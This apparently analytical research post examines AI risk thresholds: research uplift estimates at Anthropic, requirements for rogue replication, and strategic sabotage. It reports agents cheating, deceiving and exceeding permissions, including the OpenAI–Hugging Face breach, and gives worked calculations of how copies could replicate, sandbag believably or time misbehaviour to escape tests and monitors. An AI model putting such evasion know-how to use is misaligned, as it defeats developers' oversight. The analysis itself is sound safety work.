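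METR's earlier evaluation of one of these models illustrates how an AI can help to double the rate of progress without being able to fully automate research. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them centred on research and development. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before. However, it occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities with these tasks, but using other evidence as well, it judged that Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks.

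In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as evidence that the company had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

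This was enough, because the threshold applies whether Anthropic observes a doubling or expects one. Including the forecast in the threshold also addresses a weakness in METR's 2025 verdicts, which depended on separate forecasts of how capable the next models would be. But Anthropic had not conceded that a doubling had taken place, and METR's figure alone is not enough to establish one, because the two use different baselines. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, while METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, METR's baseline is too high and its estimate of the acceleration too low. The estimate would instead be too high if Anthropic progressed faster during some earlier stretch than it did on average over METR's baseline.

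### Eight times as much code

According to Anthropic, its contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In July 2026, Kwa inferred from this figure that each person was probably getting more than twice as much research done as before. This was a personal view, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with it.

The simplest version uses the Cobb-Douglas function. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI has not helped with anything else, their uplift is

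U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

where M is the increase in code output and β is the share of time they used to spend coding. Half is roughly the median of the shares that people suggested to Kwa as reasonable.

Cobb-Douglas fixes how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking or running experiments. A more general function lets this vary through a parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution. When σ is low, additional code is worth little without more of everything else. When σ is high, code can replace much of the other work. If g is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, and researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research, then

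U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Take σ = 2 and β = 0.5. The first equation becomes U = (1 + g)/2. Putting this and M = 8 into the second gives g² − 4g − 4 = 0, so g is 4.83 and U is 2.91. Kwa's results for other values are close to this:

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
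| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift depends little on how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects nearly cancel out. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time away from coding, so only an enormous speed-up could produce eight times as much code. That speed-up frees almost all their coding time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a modest speed-up is enough.

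Kwa considers the top row implausible because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding. The calculation also excludes the strictest kind of bottleneck, which Amdahl's law assumes. If extra code were worthless without a matching increase in everything else, people who used to spend half their time coding would at most double their output of code, however much AI sped up their coding.

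All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. Kwa partly relaxed this assumption by supposing that AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code. For plausible mixes of the two, the uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66.

AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early 2025 trial with open-source programmers, ten developers who worked both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with it. Adjusting for the central value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4 and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much more than this. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 and then 8.0 times in the next two quarters, although the newer models were not much wordier.

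AI also writes code that people would never have written by hand because it is barely useful. At METR, examples include a web page for viewing long agent runs and a complete second statistical analysis to check a single result. Nate Rush, one of the colleagues who disagreed, supposed that AI's code was 1.5 times as long and that about half of it had very little value. The real increase would then be closer to 2.5 times, which is an uplift of only 1.6 by the Cobb-Douglas formula. Merged code also includes code for Anthropic's commercial products, which can be valuable to the company without advancing its research. People also don't always divide their time well, especially if they enjoy coding with AI more than the alternatives. The programmers in METR's trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

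Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post from shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, estimates a smaller speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, 1.4 at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 when it was written. Part of the gap may reflect real growth, since Kwa's figure for merged code comes from the second quarter. But a single count of lines is not enough to conclude firmly that uplift exceeded two. Anthropic could test the figure by measuring how its researchers now divide their time and how much of the new code they need.

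### A doubling of progress and a tenfold uplift

A doubling in the pace of model improvement is closer to METR's tenfold criterion than it first appears. The criterion concerns how fast researchers work, and their speed has to more than double before models improve twice as fast.

The size of the uplift is disputed. Kwa used a rule from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which overall research speed is proportional to researchers' speed to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. Under this rule, Kwa's estimated uplift of 2.83 would make research 1.77 times as fast, which does not contradict Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short of" doubling its progress. A doubling would need an uplift of about 3.5. In Kwa's model, an uplift that large means AI has automated more than 90% of coding, so Kwa worried that the threshold would take effect late.

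Cotra arrives at a much higher number in three steps:

1. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve at 2.5 to 3 times the old rate for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3, partly because AI may not be responsible for the whole acceleration.
2. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, the uplift to labour has to be the square of the previous figure, so between 4 and 9.
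3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The number of human researchers still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more uplift just to keep up the new pace. After several months, the necessary uplift may be about 10.

Cotra calls the result, an uplift of 10, very uncertain. It is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report, but such reports have been unreliable before. It is also four times Kwa's central estimate for the second quarter. The two estimates apply to different months, and Kwa's includes only coding. Even so, both can be right only if uplift grew very quickly over the summer.

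If Cotra's estimate is right, Anthropic's researchers may already be at the level that METR treated as dangerous in 2025. If a doubling needs an uplift of only 3.5, they are about a third of the way there.

METR's requirement of almost fully automated engineering is consistent with an uplift of either 3.5 or nearly ten. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's merged code by August 2026, so an uplift near ten would have come with the kind of automation METR had predicted. An uplift of 3.5 would leave the requirement untested. METR also found that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe despite the acceleration, which supports treating a doubling and a catastrophe as separate events with separate requirements.

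The evidence gives much less support to full automation as a requirement. In February, Anthropic inferred a very low risk from Claude Opus 4.6's inability to replace even a junior researcher. By October, the company was probably progressing twice as fast as before, although people were still essential to the most important parts of training. METR had objected in May that AI could speed up research dramatically before automating all of it. That possibility was hypothetical then, and Anthropic now provides an actual example, though the probable speedup is only twofold and most of the evidence is withheld.

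The pace also picked up before METR had measured a 20-hour time horizon in any Anthropic model. It measured about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and about twelve for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Anthropic may have had better models internally, and METR thinks other factors contributed to the early part of the acceleration. Still, a moderate speed-up may require a time horizon much shorter than 20 hours, and METR did not intend its bound to rule one out.

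Even a moderate speed-up weakens arguments that a model is safe because it lacks a capability, since those arguments then hold for less time. With METR's doubling time of 131 days, time horizons grow by a factor of 2.6 in six months. If they doubled twice as fast, they would grow by a factor of about 7, and an evaluator who expected a five-hour horizon to reach 13 hours would instead see it reach about 35.

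A narrower range for researchers' uplift would show how close Anthropic is to METR's tenfold criterion. To narrow it, outsiders would need to know how fast the company's algorithms are improving and how much its experiments are limited by computing power. METR saw evidence on both, but Anthropic redacted it.

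## What rogue replication requires

METR applied the same lower bound of 20 hours to rogue replication as to a tenfold speed-up of research, although the two require different abilities. An AI that automates research uses computers and money supplied by a company, while a rogue AI would have to obtain its own and keep them while people tried to take them away. Some of these tasks have to succeed only once and others have to keep succeeding for months, which makes a single requirement hard to state.

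### From weights to a lasting population

METR introduced its rogue replication threat model in November 2024. It had already studied a similar threat, "autonomous replication and adaptation", which Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined by four abilities. The AI could make money, turn money into computing power, install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on new machines and improve itself, and change strategy when one failed. METR's later definition of rogue replication includes evading shutdown. Together, the two definitions give a chain of five links:

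| Link | Ability needed | How often it must work | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Theft from a guarded company, or none if the weights are public | Once for the whole population | The developer's security staff, unless the weights are public |
| Get money | Paid work, fraud or other crime | For as long as the copies have bills | Banks, fraud investigators, police |
| Get computing power | Renting servers or breaking into them, then installing the model | Once per copy, and again after each loss | Cloud companies, owners of the servers |
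| Survive shutdown attempts | Staying hidden, noticing that a method has failed, moving elsewhere | Constantly, though only some copies need to survive | Investigators who learn from each case |
| Grow to a large scale | Making copies faster than people remove them | On average, over months | All of these, probably more alert as the population grows |

Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be useful after someone had leaked or stolen a model, so they did not require the AI to steal its own weights. If anyone can download a model, obtaining the weights is no obstacle. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, good security at the leading companies will delay replication by less than a year at any given level of AI ability.

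The AI could also skip the second link by breaking into servers instead of renting them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives a rental price of $1 to $2 an hour for a server that can run a fairly capable small model. At that price, a thousand servers would cost roughly $9 million to $18 million a year. An AI that broke into servers would pay no rent, so an evaluator cannot rule out replication just by showing that a model is bad at earning money.

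### Why hostile conditions raise the requirement

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max briefly argues that the requirement is high. METR expected that, to avoid discovery by police and fraud investigators, an AI would need "significant robustness and reliability at much more complex operations" than METR's tests contain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites METR for a more specific threshold, tasks that take weeks. Two working weeks would be 80 hours, four times the 20-hour ceiling METR used in November.

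Mistakes matter more when an agent has opponents. An agent that fails one benchmark task can still pass the next, but if a bank notices that an AI has opened an account with false documents, investigators may trace its other accounts and close them all. Small risks also accumulate. A copy with a 5% risk of discovery each week has only a 7% chance of lasting a year. To have a 50% chance, it would need to keep the weekly risk down to 1.3%.

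Opponents also learn from an agent's attempts. A bank can change its checks after a fraud, while METR's tasks stay the same whatever the agent does. An agent's success rate on early attempts may therefore be a poor predictor of its success rate on later ones.

This argument is good for one copy that has to survive alone, but weaker for a group that can survive even if most of its copies fail.

### A hundred attempts at 3%

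If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose 100 copies each independently try something that has to work only once, such as getting the weights out of a company, and each has a 3% chance of success. The chance that they all fail is 0.97^100, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. An evaluator who saw 97 failures in 100 tests might call the model incapable because a single copy usually fails, even though a group of 100 would probably succeed.

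However, real attempts are unlikely to be independent. Copies of one model have the same knowledge and blind spots, and in METR's tests all of an agent's runs at a task usually ended the same way. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company has a weakness this model can exploit. If it does, each attempt succeeds 30% of the time. Otherwise every attempt fails. The average success rate is still 3%, but the chance that any of the 100 copies succeeds is only 10%.

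Failed attempts can also alert defenders. If the first attempt has a 3% chance of success and each failure lowers the next attempt's chance by a tenth, 100 attempts have a combined chance of 26%, and further attempts add almost nothing. A developer that noticed the first few attempts could switch off every copy it was running.

But a failed attempt can also make later ones more likely to succeed. Ten independent attempts at 3% have a 26% chance of at least one success. If each attempt leaves behind something that raises the next one's chance by three percentage points, the tenth has a 30% chance, and the chance of at least one success rises to 84%. A large group is therefore more dangerous than the independent calculation suggests if the agents learn from failures faster than the defenders do.

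### One copy and ten thousand

A single successful replication may produce only one running copy, which defenders could find within hours. Kinniment and colleagues were concerned about what an AI could do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. These copies could train more advanced successors, or carry out ransomware attacks and blackmail on a very large scale. To reach that number, copies have to multiply faster than people remove them.

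In a simple model, each copy makes b new copies a month on average, and people remove copies at a rate of d a month, so that a copy lasts 1/d months on average. If b is greater than d, the chance that a group of n copies eventually dies out is

(d/b)^n

and the expected size of the group grows by a factor of e^(b − d) each month. Say each copy makes one new copy a month and lasts two months, so b is 1 and d is 0.5. The descendants of a single copy then have an even chance of dying out, but those of ten copies have only a 0.1% chance. Starting from ten, the expected population passes 10,000 after about 14 months.

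Each of these copies has an 11% risk of removal every week, about eight times the weekly risk that would give a lone copy an even chance of lasting a year. So each copy may not need to be as reliable as METR expected replication to require, provided the population can replace the copies it loses.

If defenders cut the average life of a copy from two months to one in the same model, b and d become equal and the population eventually dies out. In the model, defenders remove copies one at a time, but they might do better by exploiting what the copies have in common. A shared payment method or a recognisable piece of software could expose most of the population at once.

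An AI could therefore start a brief outbreak with a low success rate if it made many attempts. For the population to last, b would have to stay above d as defenders adapted. METR's high requirement is much more plausible for a lasting population than for a brief outbreak.

### Tests of the separate steps

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues gave four agents 12 tasks they considered easier than replication in the real world. The agents completed only the easiest. In a simulated phishing attack, one agent researched a different person with the same name as the target. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of replication, but warned that the tests could not rule it out for the next generation of models.

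AISI later built RepliBench, a set of tests for the separate skills involved, such as passing a financial company's identity checks or buying computing power. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at simplified versions of the early steps (obtaining money and computing power) but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence unnoticed. It had also seen no model spontaneously try to replicate.

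Air and colleagues report that on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. If the tries are independent, a success rate of 6.7% per try is enough to reach 50%. This scoring suits a step that has to work only once, but it greatly overstates an agent's chances at a step where one failure would expose it.

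In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model small enough to run on a local machine could make a complete working copy of itself. According to Air and colleagues, the model succeeded 70% of the time when it already had access to the copy's destination.

Air and colleagues, working with the research group Palisade, added the step of breaking into the destination. They ran more than 1,000 experiments and published the results in May 2026. Among Anthropic's models, success rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) to 16% for Opus 4.5 and 81% for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Among OpenAI's, it rose from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. All three Claude models took full control of the target in at least 97% of the remaining runs, so nearly all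 of their improvement came from transferring and starting the copy. AISI had found that step to be among the hardest for models in 2025.

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen, a Chinese open model. Qwen models could copy themselves, and one with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 33% of attempts. In a separate demonstration, it spread to three more machines in 2 hours 41 minutes, with each copy launching the next attack and nobody intervening after the first instruction.

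However, success fell along the chain. A larger Qwen model succeeded 19% of the time against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. To leave one successor on average, a copy with a 6% success rate would have to attack about 17 targets before it was removed, compared with three at a 33% success rate.

In the experiments, researchers supplied the target machines. Each had one easily exploited flaw, no other defences and the specialised processors that the copied model needed. Air and colleagues did not test finding suitable servers on the open internet, which they think is probably the main bottleneck. Their results therefore support a much lower requirement for copying a model onto an unprotected machine, but do not give a real-world value for b.

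### Agents in real outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hack lasted several days, and the agents coordinated it on a message board OpenAI had not authorised, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, write that 1,196 of the tens of thousands of agents running that month found the board. These agents had started out independent, but more than 700 of them used the board to discuss cheating on their assigned task, and within four hours the group had developed a general way to cheat.

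This is strong evidence against treating parallel attempts as independent, and in this case the dependence helped the agents. It also weakens METR's assumption that an AI would face vigilant opponents. Agents had been using the board since May, and Leech and Fraser find that OpenAI repeatedly failed to monitor, detect and respond to the agents' activity on its own computers.

Defenders reacted once the hack was public. By the end of September, a Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on rogue AI (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI has acknowledged that the breach was serious.

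The Hugging Face agents did not have to support themselves, since OpenAI was paying for their computers. In that respect the incident is closer to a rogue deployment inside a company than to rogue replication. METR had already judged such a deployment plausible on a small scale. The incident tells us about agents' ability to break into servers and avoid notice, but much less about their ability to earn income or survive after discovery.

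In a second incident, also in July, agents had more direct contact with people who could resist. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

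METR had been unable to use its own software tasks to put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities, yet the agent could not get past one careful person. This supports METR's view that performance on software tasks overstates what an agent can do against opposition. The support is limited because an agent that approached many projects would need only one careless maintainer. AISI found that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on human vigilance. One agent also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and reused.

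The case is also useful evidence on speed of detection. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security staff noticed it on 28 July, when unusual traffic set off an alert. They then stopped every run within about an hour, which was easy because AISI controlled the machines. Nobody could do the same to copies spread across servers with different owners in different countries.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. It was also unsure how far the agents understood that they were affecting the real world. The incident is therefore evidence of what agents could attempt without specific instructions, but not of how often they would behave this way in ordinary use. The agents were trying to complete their exercise, and AISI reported no attempt to replicate.

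### Income and resistance to shutdown

None of these tests or incidents required an AI to cover its costs for months. RepliBench includes simplified tasks about getting money, but getting a single payment is much easier than earning a steady income, because customers complain and banks review accounts. The agents in Air and colleagues' study didn't have to pay for servers because they took over ones that the researchers had provided.

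Evidence on surviving shutdown is almost as limited. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an automated process periodically scales down an agent's services to reclaim resources. This does put the agent under threat of termination, but a scheduled process is much easier to survive than an investigator who looks for the remaining copies and warns other companies.

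*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, rates the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative. It compares the study by Pan and colleagues, which weakly supports the idea that models can replicate, with the RepliBench paper, which is weak evidence against it. Neither demonstrates sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles. Both date from 2025, so they do not settle what models in late 2026 can do.

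Developers have less reason than before to fill these gaps. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety policy once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. Anthropic reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and had removed it from the policy's thresholds by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay a model's release.

A more informative test would run for weeks on an isolated network. The agent would start with a small budget and pay for its servers out of simulated earnings, while human defenders tried to find and remove its copies. Evaluators could then estimate b and d directly, and see whether b stayed above d once the defenders had learned how the agent worked.

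## What strategic sabotage requires

An AI that sabotaged its developer would not need money or servers of its own. AI companies already run agents on their own computers to edit code, run experiments and analyse test results. An agent with that access could do serious damage quickly, for example by changing one number in the script that scores a safety test. Even so, METR relied mainly on GPT-5's time horizon when it judged in August 2025 that the model was unlikely to be able to sabotage further AI development.

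### What a time horizon leaves out

A programmer could change that number in about a minute, and in 2023 GPT-4 could complete more than half of METR's tasks of that length. Choosing the number is much harder. The agent would have to know which tests influence a release decision, how large an error would change the decision, and which errors a reviewer would notice. A newcomer might need days to work this out, so the whole operation could count as a long task. It would still differ from METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. A saboteur has to judge what is worth damaging and gets little feedback until the plan works or fails.

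The agent also has to conceal what it has done, leaving no clear evidence in the code, its messages or any reasoning the company can read. An agent can score well on METR's tasks without concealing anything.

Consistency matters because a company runs many copies of a model, and they normally cannot consult one another. If one copy carries out a plan clumsily or describes it openly, the company may start to examine the others. The copies may also have to act at the right frequency. Suppose a plan requires misbehaviour at least once in 10 million real uses but never in 10,000 tests. The tests would almost certainly reveal a rate of 1 in 1,000, while at 1 in a billion the misbehaviour would probably never happen. To have at least a 90% chance of meeting both conditions, the copies must misbehave at a rate between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4 million, each without knowing what the others have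 done. Anthropic tried to test Claude Opus 4.6 on this skill, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The model performed poorly, but Anthropic had no confidence in the result because the test had clearly failed to draw out the model's full ability.

An agent's opportunity for sabotage depends on the company. An agent needs much less skill if it can merge code without review than if a suspicious expert reads every change. The capability needed for sabotage can therefore fall as soon as a company gives its agents new permissions, even though the model stays the same.

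### Corrupted tests, weakened research and slow interference

Corrupting a capability evaluation probably requires the least skill, because a model can do it by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging), and failing a task is easier than completing it. The model does have to recognise that it is being tested, which METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could do relatively easily with METR's own tasks.

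It then has to fail believably. A model with a true 50% time horizon of eight hours might try to pass for one with a two-hour horizon. If its logistic curve is as steep as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, its copies would have to deliberately fail 16% of the 30-minute tasks they could have completed, 34% of the two-hour tasks and 52% of the eight-hour tasks. If they failed every task longer than two hours instead, their success rate would drop from 76% to zero at that point, and evaluators could notice.

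Weakening safety research takes more judgement. An agent could introduce a bug that makes a faulty safeguard seem to work. It would have to know that this result mattered, and understand the experiment about as well as the researchers who check it. Someone might also repeat the experiment and get a different result. The agent could instead persuade a team to pursue an unpromising idea. Deliberately bad advice is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. But the agent would need enough research taste to know which ideas are unpromising, and Anthropic's employees found that Opus 4.6 lacked research taste.

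In gradual interference, many copies would each do slightly worse safety work than they could, for months. No single act would require much skill or prove anything. Suppose agents normally fail a share p of their tasks but fail a larger share q when the task concerns safety. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a company would have to compare about

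n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(q − p)²

tasks of each kind. If p is 20% and q is 22%, n is about 6,500. If q is 40%, n is only about 80. Slight interference is therefore hard to detect but costs the company just two extra failures in every hundred safety tasks. Interference strong enough to cripple the research would show up quickly if anyone made the comparison, although safety tasks might also fail more often simply because they are harder.

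For gradual interference, the copies mainly need a shared inclination to do poor safety work. Whether they have it depends on their alignment, meaning how well an AI's goals and behaviour match what its developer intended. Even a mediocre model with this inclination could do some harm, whereas a highly skilled model would pose little threat of this kind without it.

### Why METR narrowed its assessment

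Sabotage is hard to define, which is one reason METR left the general threat out of its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For example, an agent that cheats on a programming task and reports success damages its developer's research, even if its only aim is to appear to have finished the task.

METR also thought that a convincing assessment might require working much more closely with the developer. Its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were enough to measure the model's skills, but the model's opportunity for sabotage depends on OpenAI's internal permissions and review procedures. METR kept in scope only the part of the threat that could invalidate its own results, which was tampering with evidence.

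### Anthropic's sabotage reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the models the company had deployed that summer. Anthropic could examine its own procedures, and it did the assessment as practice for possible future obligations under its safety policy. The report defined sabotage risk as the risk of "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes".

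The pilot covered nine routes to such an outcome. Five concerned the developer's own work:

- diffuse sandbagging on safety research
- targeted sabotage of safety research
- hidden backdoors in code that would help future misaligned models
- poisoned training data
- damaging leaks

In two other routes, the AI ran without permission, one outside the company and one inside it. The last two were sabotage at other AI developers and sabotage of major governments' decisions. The February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 dropped the route through leaks and kept the rest.

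The main claims changed more than the routes did:

| Report | Anthropic's rating of the risk | Main claims about capability | Other main claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible | Opus 4 is unreliable on tasks that need more than tens of minutes of autonomous work; it cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals |
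| February 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | The model is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment; its limits make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals; the assessment found no evidence of any |
| August 2026, on Claude Mythos 5 and others | Low | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Seven claims about misalignment, safeguards and threat models |

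In 2025, the argument that risk was low rested largely on the models' inability to carry out sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with Anthropic's conclusion. METR thought a very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 attempts, might make Opus 4 reliable on hour-long software tasks, but it considered even that reliability far below what sabotage would need.

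METR also criticised Anthropic for not explaining how it had judged the complexity of targeted sabotage of safety research and poisoning of training data. METR thought existing models might conceivably manage such sabotage at a company that took no precautions. The two judgements are consistent only if the capability required depends on the precautions. Being reliable for an hour may be enough at a company with no safeguards but far too little at one with strong safeguards.

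METR and Anthropic disagreed more seriously about concealment. METR mostly accepted that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but asked how complex the tasks had to be and suggested that Anthropic state a task length. It also thought the model might not need to reason in words about simple matters, such as whether it was in a test or whether to keep quiet about a goal. Training could make such behaviour instinctive, especially if it had penalised the model for expressing misaligned thoughts. Anthropic first told METR that this kind of pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

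The two organisations also disagreed about sandbagging. Anthropic argued that a misaligned model would gain little by looking weak, because it would get less access and fewer chances for sabotage. METR replied that such a model might hide its abilities or mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for more capable successors or better opportunities. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a model that needs more access to carry out sabotage, but weaker for one that already has enough.

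### The argument for Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Anthropic had put alignment first and made its claims about capability depend partly on its tests and safeguards. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two main objections.

One concern was that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on Opus 4.6's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees that it had also used to assess automated research, and METR doubted that this would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. METR asked Anthropic to state, in a form that a test could refute, which capabilities sabotage seemed to require or how complex a task each route to sabotage involved. METR withdrew this request after Anthropic revised the report in early March. Anthropic had also found Opus 4.6 significantly better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task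 unnoticed when instructed to do so, but it later told METR that flaws in the experiment had probably inflated the result.

METR's other objection was that the alignment assessment might not be sensitive enough. A model may behave well only because it recognises that a scenario is a test. METR had also found misbehaviour that the assessment missed. While measuring time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. The cheating suggested to METR that other misbehaviour might have gone unnoticed, though it is far from a coherent plan for sabotage.

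METR was therefore unsure whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals from Anthropic. This uncertainty most weakened Anthropic's case that diffuse sandbagging, poisoned training data and sabotage of government decisions added little risk, because that case relied on the alignment assessment. METR only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic about these three routes, but fully agreed about the other five.

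METR wanted one more assumption stated openly: that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale. Another company might have weaker safeguards, so the same model could have better opportunities for sabotage there than at Anthropic.

METR wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability. That record is good evidence against crude misbehaviour but much weaker evidence about sabotage, because successful sabotage would not produce a visible incident.

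### The August 2026 argument and METR's review

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic raised its rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from very low to low in August. Anthropic also began distinguishing pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It thought its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had failed to notice. But if they did, it thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

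These two judgements are not fully independent, because a model that could hide its misalignment from Anthropic's assessment would probably also be good at evading safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that such misalignment has a 2% chance and that safeguards would fail against it 40% of the time. The chance of a catastrophe is then 0.8%. If the safeguards instead failed 90% of the time against a model that could hide its misalignment, the chance would be 1.8%. Much of the rest of the argument therefore depends on the claim that the models lack strong covert capabilities. Anthropic acknowledged that these capabilities might be stronger than it believed and might change suddenly with scale.

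In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed no conclusions during Anthropic's check. Reviewers working on these terms can find weak reasoning in an argument, but they are much less likely to find a factual error like the one about training pressure, which was discovered in 2025 only because METR asked for more information.

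### From one requirement to a graded scale

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 took a different approach. It assessed how substantial a rogue deployment AI companies' internal agents could achieve. In its progress report for March to June, METR summarised the answer:

| What the agents would have to do | METR's judgement |
|---|---|
| Start a minimal rogue deployment | They plausibly had the ability and motive |
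| Hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company | They did not have the ability |
| Keep such a deployment running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down | They did not have the ability |

Each row has its own capability requirement, so agents can meet one and still fall well short of the next. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. On this scale, its verdict can change by degrees as agents improve. In 2025, METR judged only whether agents would stay below the level it thought a threat required. A company could also raise the requirements on this scale by getting better at investigating its agents and shutting them down.

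The scale reflects skills that time horizons largely don't measure. An agent could start a small deployment with engineering skill alone, but to keep a large one hidden from people looking for it, the agent would also need strategic judgement, stealth and the ability to anticipate an adversary. METR had found agents weak in these areas.

METR assessed motive separately and found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no case in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent trying to complete a task might start a few unauthorised processes, but it has little reason to damage safety research over many months. The evidence of motive is therefore stronger for a minimal deployment than for strategic sabotage.

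METR also found that companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and could fail if an agent disabled or fooled them. Such failures matter because a company will not begin an active investigation until something makes it suspicious. A deployment that could not survive an investigation might therefore still do harm before one began. OpenAI's agents had been using their unauthorised message board for about two months before the Hugging Face breach in July 2026.

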